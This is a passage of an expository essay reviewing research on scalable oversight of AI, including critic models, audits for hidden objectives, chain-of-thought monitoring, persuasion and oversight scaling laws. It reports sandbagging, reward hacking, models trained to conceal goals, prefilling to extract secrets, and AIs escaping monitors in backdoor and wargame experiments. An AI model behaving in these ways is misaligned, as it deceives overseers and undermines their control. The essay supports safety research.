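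To test whether the help really worked, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and record the flaw. Labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it, so even with help they missed more than half of the flaws. The writers judged 73% of the unaided criticisms and 71% of the assisted ones valid, so the help barely reduced accuracy.

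Two years later, OpenAI applied the same idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the altered code, typically taking about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had trained to write critiques, also reviewed it. Raters who couldn't see where a critique came from then judged whether it mentioned the planted bug.

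CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. They also raised many more trivial objections and reported more bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more comprehensive reviews than unaided reviewers, with fewer false alarms than CriticGPT produced alone. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms, and they didn't know which balance would give the best feedback for training. False alarms could seriously harm training, as the bluffing critics in Kenton and colleagues' debates suggest.

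Results on planted bugs may overstate the critic's ability. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. The natural bugs are also a biased sample, because a human rater had already spotted all of them. Neither collection includes natural errors that nobody has noticed, which matter most when an AI is more capable than its overseers.

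OpenAI came closer to such errors by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and someone who has just read a complaint may be inclined to agree with it. Still, the results are good evidence that human raters had approved some answers with serious faults.

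Much stronger models still miss errors that people have documented. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on known errors in BIXBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from biology. Gemini 3.0 Flash found 45.8% of the errors from the task definitions alone, and 66.7% when it also had summaries of AI agents' attempts at the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found fewer errors with the summaries than without them. Every model missed an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio" in one question, with or without the summaries. Perhaps any reader who settles on one meaning immediately can easily overlook an ambiguity.

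When a critic misses a planted flaw, the score doesn't show whether the model failed to notice the flaw or noticed it and wrote about something else. Testers could separate these cases by also asking the model to rate the altered and unaltered versions of the same program. If it consistently rates the altered version lower but its critiques leave out the bug, it is failing to communicate what it knows. This test would in effect measure D − C using flaws whose existence doesn't depend on a labeller's opinion. It would still cover only flaws that a person can invent and describe, and in OpenAI's experiment those were mostly in short pieces of code. A complex bug in real software may be spread over many lines.

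### Training a model to keep a secret

Critics in these tests had no particular reason to hide a flaw. To find out whether an overseer can recover something a model withholds, researchers use auditing games, in which they train a model to have a secret and ask investigators to discover it.

Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Its researchers trained a model to do whatever the reward models used in RLHF would rate highly, and to hide this goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

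*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay connected with Anthropic's work on auditing, gives reasons to value this test: the model could state its goal but withheld it, and it behaved badly in ways that nobody had trained directly. A weakness of the test was that the training data included documents that more or less spelled out the goal, so an investigator who found one, or got the model to repeat one, had most of the answer.

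In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to guess each secret using various techniques. The most effective ones used prefilling, where the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Training a model to deny knowing something evidently doesn't stop it from completing an admission that someone else has begun.

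For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on fictional documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which was more effective.

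The investigator was an AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most versions, use an additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, had a second model write varied opening passages for the model under investigation to continue as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activations helped less. One of these, intended to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

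The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but in 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger training. On these harder models, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had tested only the easier models would have greatly overestimated the tools.

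Allowing ten guesses makes the test easier, though perhaps less than it seems. According to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, most of the work in an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis, and checking it is relatively easy, so an overseer with ten suspicions could follow up each one.

The agents also failed to understand some of the evidence they received. One model, given impossible programming problems, wrote code that returned the answers the tests expected. A tool that picks out interpretable patterns in a model's activations found patterns related to the inputs and outputs of competition problems. These were directly relevant, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, conversation summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic, and the agents mistook this for flattery. The informed judge has to understand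 the AI's reasons, so a tool that only displays them is not enough.

### Why planted knowledge may be easier to find

Researchers usually plant a secret by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and interpretable part of the model's internal representations. Knowledge that a model acquired by itself may be spread more widely. A tool could therefore look effective in these tests when it mostly detects traces of recent training.

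Planted secrets also have to be simple enough to state, because researchers must be able to train them into an AI and grade an investigator's guesses. This rules out the statistical patterns and unnamed concepts that make some of an AI's reasons hard to convey. Because researchers choose the secrets, someone tuning an AI investigator may unintentionally steer it towards the ones used in the test.

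Some natural faults may be easier to find than planted ones, because nobody has trained the model to hide them. In *AuditBench*, chat alone reliably exposed models that flattered users or promoted themselves, because they did so in ordinary replies. So the direction of the bias is uncertain in some cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures how much interpretability tools improve predictions about a model, also treats it as unclear whether a tool that works on planted behaviours will work on natural ones.

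One remedy is to test investigators on faults that became known after a model's release. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* suggests using the reward hacking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet or the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. These faults arose naturally, but such a test covers only faults that somebody has already noticed, a limitation shared by OpenAI's collection of natural bugs. A newer AI investigator might even have read about the faults it is being tested on.

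A developer therefore learns more when investigators fail to recover a planted secret than when they succeed. If investigators can't recover a secret that fits in one sentence, there is little reason to trust them to recover an AI's reasons when those take longer to state.

### What written reasoning can show

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and an overseer who reads it may find reasons that the answer leaves out. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a way to measure how useful this is. It defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, usually another AI, to predict a chosen property of a model's actions from what the monitor can see.

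The researchers' tests require cases where the truth is known, and they obtain these in several ways. An intervention test changes something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and checks whether the model's answers change. If they do, the hint was a cause, and a good monitor should find signs of it in the model's reasoning. In one such test, the researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it had advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. In its reasoning, the model decided to pick a wrong answer deliberately. Intervention tests bear most directly on the informed-overseer criterion, because the researchers know one of the model's reasons.

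A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of several theorems, and checks whether the monitor can tell which way the model used. An outcome test uses tasks where the result alone shows what the model did. For example, if a programming task is impossible and the model's code passes every test anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to see this in the model's reasoning.

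The basic score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises 13 evaluations in 24 settings. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could see the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. But monitors did very poorly on one test of whether a model's reasoning revealed sycophancy. This exception is a problem because human raters tend to reward agreement, so sycophancy is what they most need help noticing.

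Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint, helped monitors further, but less so if they saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning before it. OpenAI concludes that models aren't forthcoming in their replies but reveal more in their reasoning, so an overseer who only asks a model for its reasons may learn less than one who reads its reasoning.

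Each evaluation tests for one property that the researchers chose in advance, so a high score doesn't mean that the written reasoning contains all of a model's reasons. A monitor could correctly report that a model used a hint but miss another cause nobody thought to ask about. Guan, Wang and colleagues say that the reasoning need not reflect the model's internal process, as long as a monitor can identify the property being tested.

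Written reasoning would also lose much of its value if models learned to control it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 models. Researchers told them, for instance, to avoid certain words in their reasoning or to write it entirely in lower case. Depending on the model, they complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. These low rates suggested that models would find it hard to deceive a monitor by controlling their reasoning, although following such instructions is only a rough substitute for hiding a bad intention.

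OpenAI's later paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), is less reassuring. It found that models better at predicting text before any further training can also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. The effect of reinforcement learning evidently varies, since it reduced one small model's control more than tenfold in the March study. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

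OpenAI has released datasets and code from its evaluations so that other developers can track such changes. Developers may also be able to reverse some of them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, so that someone reading the reasoning could better predict the output. The method uses no monitor during training, which avoids teaching the model to fool one. It improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had become less revealing. In models without that problem, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

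An AI's reasoning can predict its output without explaining it. If a loan system wrote "this application should be rejected" and then rejected it, its reasoning would predict the decision perfectly, but the overseer would still not know whether the applicant's ethnicity had influenced it.

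## Why a good test result can mislead

A method can do well in every test described so far and still give poor feedback once a developer relies on it. The overseers will be different people, the AI will be more capable, and many of its outputs will have no known correct answer to check against. Testers can look for early signs of most of these problems.

### What the overseers already knew

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who questioned a chat assistant answered exam questions better than they or the assistant could alone, which might mean that they had learned to judge the assistant's claims. But *Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reanalyzed the data and found that participants sent more messages on questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on questions they got right (4.5). In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 5.8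 and 3.6. Clearing the conversation can expose inconsistencies, but participants who did so at least once were also less likely to be right.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that much of the gain came from people giving the answer when they knew it and accepting the assistant's when they didn't.

As a rough estimate, suppose participants knew the answers to 43% of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest. They would then score 43 + 57/4, or about 57%, which matches their actual score without the assistant. If they accepted the assistant's answer instead of guessing, and it was right on 65.6% of those questions, as it was overall, they would score 43 + 0.656 × 57, or about 80%. Their actual score with the assistant was 75.4%. The assistant was probably less accurate than usual on questions that people found hard, but accepting its answers could still account for the whole gain,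 even if no one evaluated an argument.

The gain also disappears as the assistant improves. Once the assistant knows everything the participants know, the same strategy only matches the assistant's own score.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People presumably ask more when they find a question hard, so wrong answers would tend to follow longer conversations even if the questioning helped. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern in the questions about stories, where participants had little knowledge of their own.

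Testers can avoid the problem by choosing questions that overseers can't answer unaided. They should then compare the overseers' accuracy with the score from accepting every answer the AI gave.

### Research that makes people more confident

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind. In one, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a first guess and then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four.

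Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which is a clear success compared with unaided people. But they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers, so their own judgement made the result slightly worse.

Half of the participants had also read an AI-written argument for each answer before they began. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, which was not a clear overall benefit. But they were more accurate than the others when the model's direct answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had found something similar with weak models as judges. Oversight matters most in these cases, and an overall average can hide them because the AI is usually right.

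In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, or worked out the answer from its replies. Catching contradictions is a useful skill with a model like GPT-3.5, but it would be much less useful with a model whose false claims were consistent.

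The other experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without using AI. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received an AI-written list of points worth checking.

The group without the list was right 74% of the time and the group with it 73%. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting GPT-4's answers. The list may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help.

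The researchers also asked participants how confident they were at each stage. After searching the web, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, an AI might quote a rule of contract law correctly and then misapply it. Someone who looks up the rule finds the quotation accurate and trusts the conclusion more. The researchers offered the later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the effect.

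The criterion's clause about unlimited reflection helps only if extra time improves the judge's verdict, and in this result extra time made some mistaken people more certain. Testers can check for this by recording people's confidence before and after the research and reporting it separately for the cases where the AI is wrong.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answer lowered scores in the main experiment, especially since two of the ten scored only 50% and 58%. But the comparison is easy to add, and testers should include it.

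Hiding the AI's answer may not be enough if overseers can guess it. An evaluator deciding whether a model is aligned already knows what the model would say about itself, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is so often right about other things.

Both experiments used old models and very simple methods. In the version published in March 2026, Recchia and colleagues write that little can be concluded from their results about the promise of scalable oversight in general. Their choice of baseline matters more. Most experiments on debate compared it with consultancy, where a judge who always agreed with the consultant would have scored 50%. A real assistant would usually defend its own best answer, so agreeing with it would work much better. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which a method had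 beaten such an assistant.

### Judges who are persuaded instead of informed

An overseer who hears an AI's arguments may change their mind because they have learned something or because the AI is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI is. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

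The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI's effect was 4.6 points larger. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

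When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

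This is a problem for oversight that relies on a single AI adviser, but it doesn't show that debate fails. Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, and the outcome was an opinion about policy, with no right answer for the listener to find. In a debate, both sides would have the AI's advantages, and the test is whether the side telling the truth wins more often. Khan and colleagues found that it did, and that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

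The result weakens one assumption behind debate. If judges rarely notice false claims by themselves, the opponent has to point out every false claim that matters. Suppose one debater makes 37 claims and the other has room to answer 12. The remaining 25 go unchallenged, and the judge may count them in the first debater's favour. Equal word limits don't fully solve this, because refuting a claim often takes longer than making one. Tight limits should still help, since they removed the AI's advantage over the debaters, but they leave less room for the evidence the judge needs, as Kenton and colleagues found.

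The AI's effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. People may have reconsidered, or they may have forgotten the arguments. Either way, a verdict recorded just after a conversation can differ from the one the same person would give later, and training normally uses the immediate verdict. Asking a sample of judges again after a few weeks would show how large this difference is in a debate.

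An ordinary test with an answer key detects harmful persuasion because the judge's accuracy falls. But it detects only the persuasion that the debaters in the test were capable of. A developer who plans to train an AI on a judge's verdicts should first train debaters against that judge and check whether it remains accurate on the questions where the false side argues most fluently.

### When the gap in ability grows

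A developer might test a method with one overseer and one AI and then apply it to a much stronger AI. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict what would happen. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, the AI trying to escape oversight. Each model gets a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

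p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard whose rating is 400 points lower wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measure general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play it, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once more general ability no longer helps.

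The slope of that line is how fast a player's skill at the game rises with its general ability. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini start with equal ratings in a game, and the Houdini then gains 400 points of general ability. If the Houdini's slope is 0.5, it gains 200 points in the game, and the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If the slope is zero, the Guard's chance stays at 50% however capable the Houdini becomes. Oversight therefore works best in games where extra ability helps the Guard a lot and the Houdini very little.

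The researchers fitted these lines for four games, with language models in every role:

- In Debate, the Guard judges an argument between two debaters.
- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for hidden malicious behaviour.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, while another model narrates.

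Another proposal is to oversee a strong AI in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, two steps succeed 81% of the time and ten steps only 35%. Using more steps makes each one easier but adds chances to fail.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed with the best number of steps and an AI whose general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. The calculated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

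Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge who tosses a coin wins it 50% of the time. In the other games, as the researchers point out, random players almost never win. The fairer comparison is how far each method gets from chance to certain success. For Debate, this is

(51.7 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 3.4%.

For the other games, where chance is close to zero, it is roughly the success rate, between 9% and 14%. Debate does worst by this measure. At larger gaps, its success rate settles at about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

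These percentages are extrapolated from straight lines fitted to the models of early 2025, so they shouldn't be used to predict how often oversight of a current model would succeed. The more lasting question is whether a Guard who wins has judged as well as an informed judge, who would know which player was lying and where the backdoor was, and would win practically every time. A loss is therefore good evidence that the overseer fell short of that standard, but a win is much weaker evidence that the overseer met it.

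In Backdoor Code, the Guard also wins if the Houdini's backdoor doesn't work. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot. The Guard therefore beat weaker models partly because they wrote backdoors that didn't work. In Wargames, a model decides how the story ends, and the transcripts reflect its storytelling habits. For example, the person the AI was trying to manipulate was a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma in 12% of them.

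Debate gave the most hopeful results. On a set of questions that test truthfulness, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers, since every judge got questions of the same difficulty. A judge who already knows the answer technically meets the criterion of matching the informed judge on that question, but this success won't carry over to questions whose answers only the AI knows.

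A tester could distinguish these explanations by having every judge also answer without a debate and measuring only how much the debate improves the answers. The questions should also get harder as the debaters get stronger, since developers will give more capable systems harder work. If the improvement shrinks at each step, the developer has some warning before the gap between the judges and the debaters becomes as large as the one that matters.

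### Work that nobody can mark

All of these checks need someone or something that knows the right answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, discusses tasks for which no such reference exists. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. The paper's main example is an overall safety assessment, in which AI agents and people use a body of research to estimate the probability that the next AI isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).

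Experts can't replace an answer key if they all make the same mistake. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. A panel of the best physicists would have marked down a paper that denied it. Physicists corrected the mistake because they could test the idea, and an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led them to abandon it. For alignment, the most direct test might be to give an AI real power and see what it does, but the assessment is supposed to make that safe first. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off between feedback that is direct and feedback that is safe.

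Training an AI on reviewers' approval makes its work harder to check, because it selects for errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an AI's research reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers can detect 80. After training, 75 of the detectable errors are gone. Reviewers now find 5 errors instead of 80 and conclude that the work is excellent. But all 20 undetectable errors remain, and they now make up 80% of the total.

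Some of the remaining errors may be unlike any a human colleague would make. The researchers imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer used to human work might not think to check the file name.

Even if every paper is sound, combining their results is difficult. Suppose ten papers each find no sign of scheming, and each would have a 10% chance of missing it. If the papers were independent, the chance that all ten would miss it would be one in ten billion. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how the AI behaves, and the theory has a 5% chance of being false. If a false theory would make every paper miss the scheming, the chance of missing it is at least 5%, and more papers based on the same theory would not lower it. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely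 to share such assumptions.

Debate could help with parts of this work; a debater might point out the file name, for example. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives two reasons to doubt that debate is enough. Some of the smaller questions still require difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to a new model. And existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine probabilistic answers that depend on one another.

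A commenter on the LessWrong summary of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* expects people to notice that AI research contains errors and to trust all of it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones, and wasted effort would be a bigger problem than false confidence. That is plausible for the average paper, but people can discount the research by the right amount only if they know how often it is wrong, and reviewers who miss errors will underestimate how often.

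Another commenter, who works on verifying physical AI systems, thinks part of the problem is easier than it looks. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many they have tested, and keep looking for ones they left out. This turns a vague judgement about behaviour into something they can count. The commenter concedes that the method doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions, and that it works least well when a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

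According to a further comment, the problem may go deeper than how evidence is combined. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of mortgages using correlations from a period in which house prices had only risen. Everyone shared the same mistaken picture of the market, so better arithmetic would not have saved the banks.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) is more optimistic about experimental work. Carlsmith thinks much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects more trouble with conceptual research, where the main way to check a result is for people to think about it. This division seems about right. A developer may be able to tell whether oversight improves the design of an experiment, but will find it much harder to tell whether it improves the final judgement about safety.

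*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* recommends testing oversight of such work on substitute tasks with known answers. Some would be like those used in sandwiching. Others would come from research projects that finished after the AI's training data ended, so the outcome is known but the AI hasn't read it. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to try to find with AI help.

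The finished projects seem particularly useful, because testers could include some whose results surprised the experts. If overseers do well only where expert opinion turned out to be right, the method is probably reproducing that opinion. But somebody eventually found the answer to every stand-in task, so the developer still has to assume that a method that works on these tasks also works where nobody has found the answer.

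### From experiments to everyday use

No experiment can fully reproduce the conditions in which a company would use an oversight method, and there is little public experience of such use. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there was no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using these oversight protocols in production.

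The nearest recent examples don't contradict this. Google DeepMind's debate training in 2026 was a research experiment on mathematics problems. Anthropic tried an idea for learning from weak labels in its production training system, but that was also a trial. Companies publish only part of what they do, so some may use these methods without documenting them. Without that documentation, outsiders can't learn from any failures.

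The most obvious difference between an experiment and everyday use is how much AI work people have to check. Bodkin and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. If each check took 20 minutes, as in the freelancers' experiment, checking 1,000 outputs a day would take about 42 people working eight hours each and doing nothing else.

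Bodkin and colleagues therefore expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They also found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line of code as output grew. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, likewise count limited attention among the main bottlenecks in human supervision, alongside biased judgement and lack of expertise. A test in which each participant carefully judges a few dozen outputs is weak evidence of how the same person would judge the thousandth. Testers could find out by giving participants a realistic workload and planting errors late in the day.

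Bodkin and colleagues propose that companies also test overseers' understanding directly. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research or engineering, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from an AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Few other proposals test both what overseers understand and the verdicts they give. But the audit wouldn't require them to explain why the company's models behave as they do, because nobody in the industry can yet do that reliably. A team could pass the audit on a new training method without knowing why the resulting AI produced any of its outputs.
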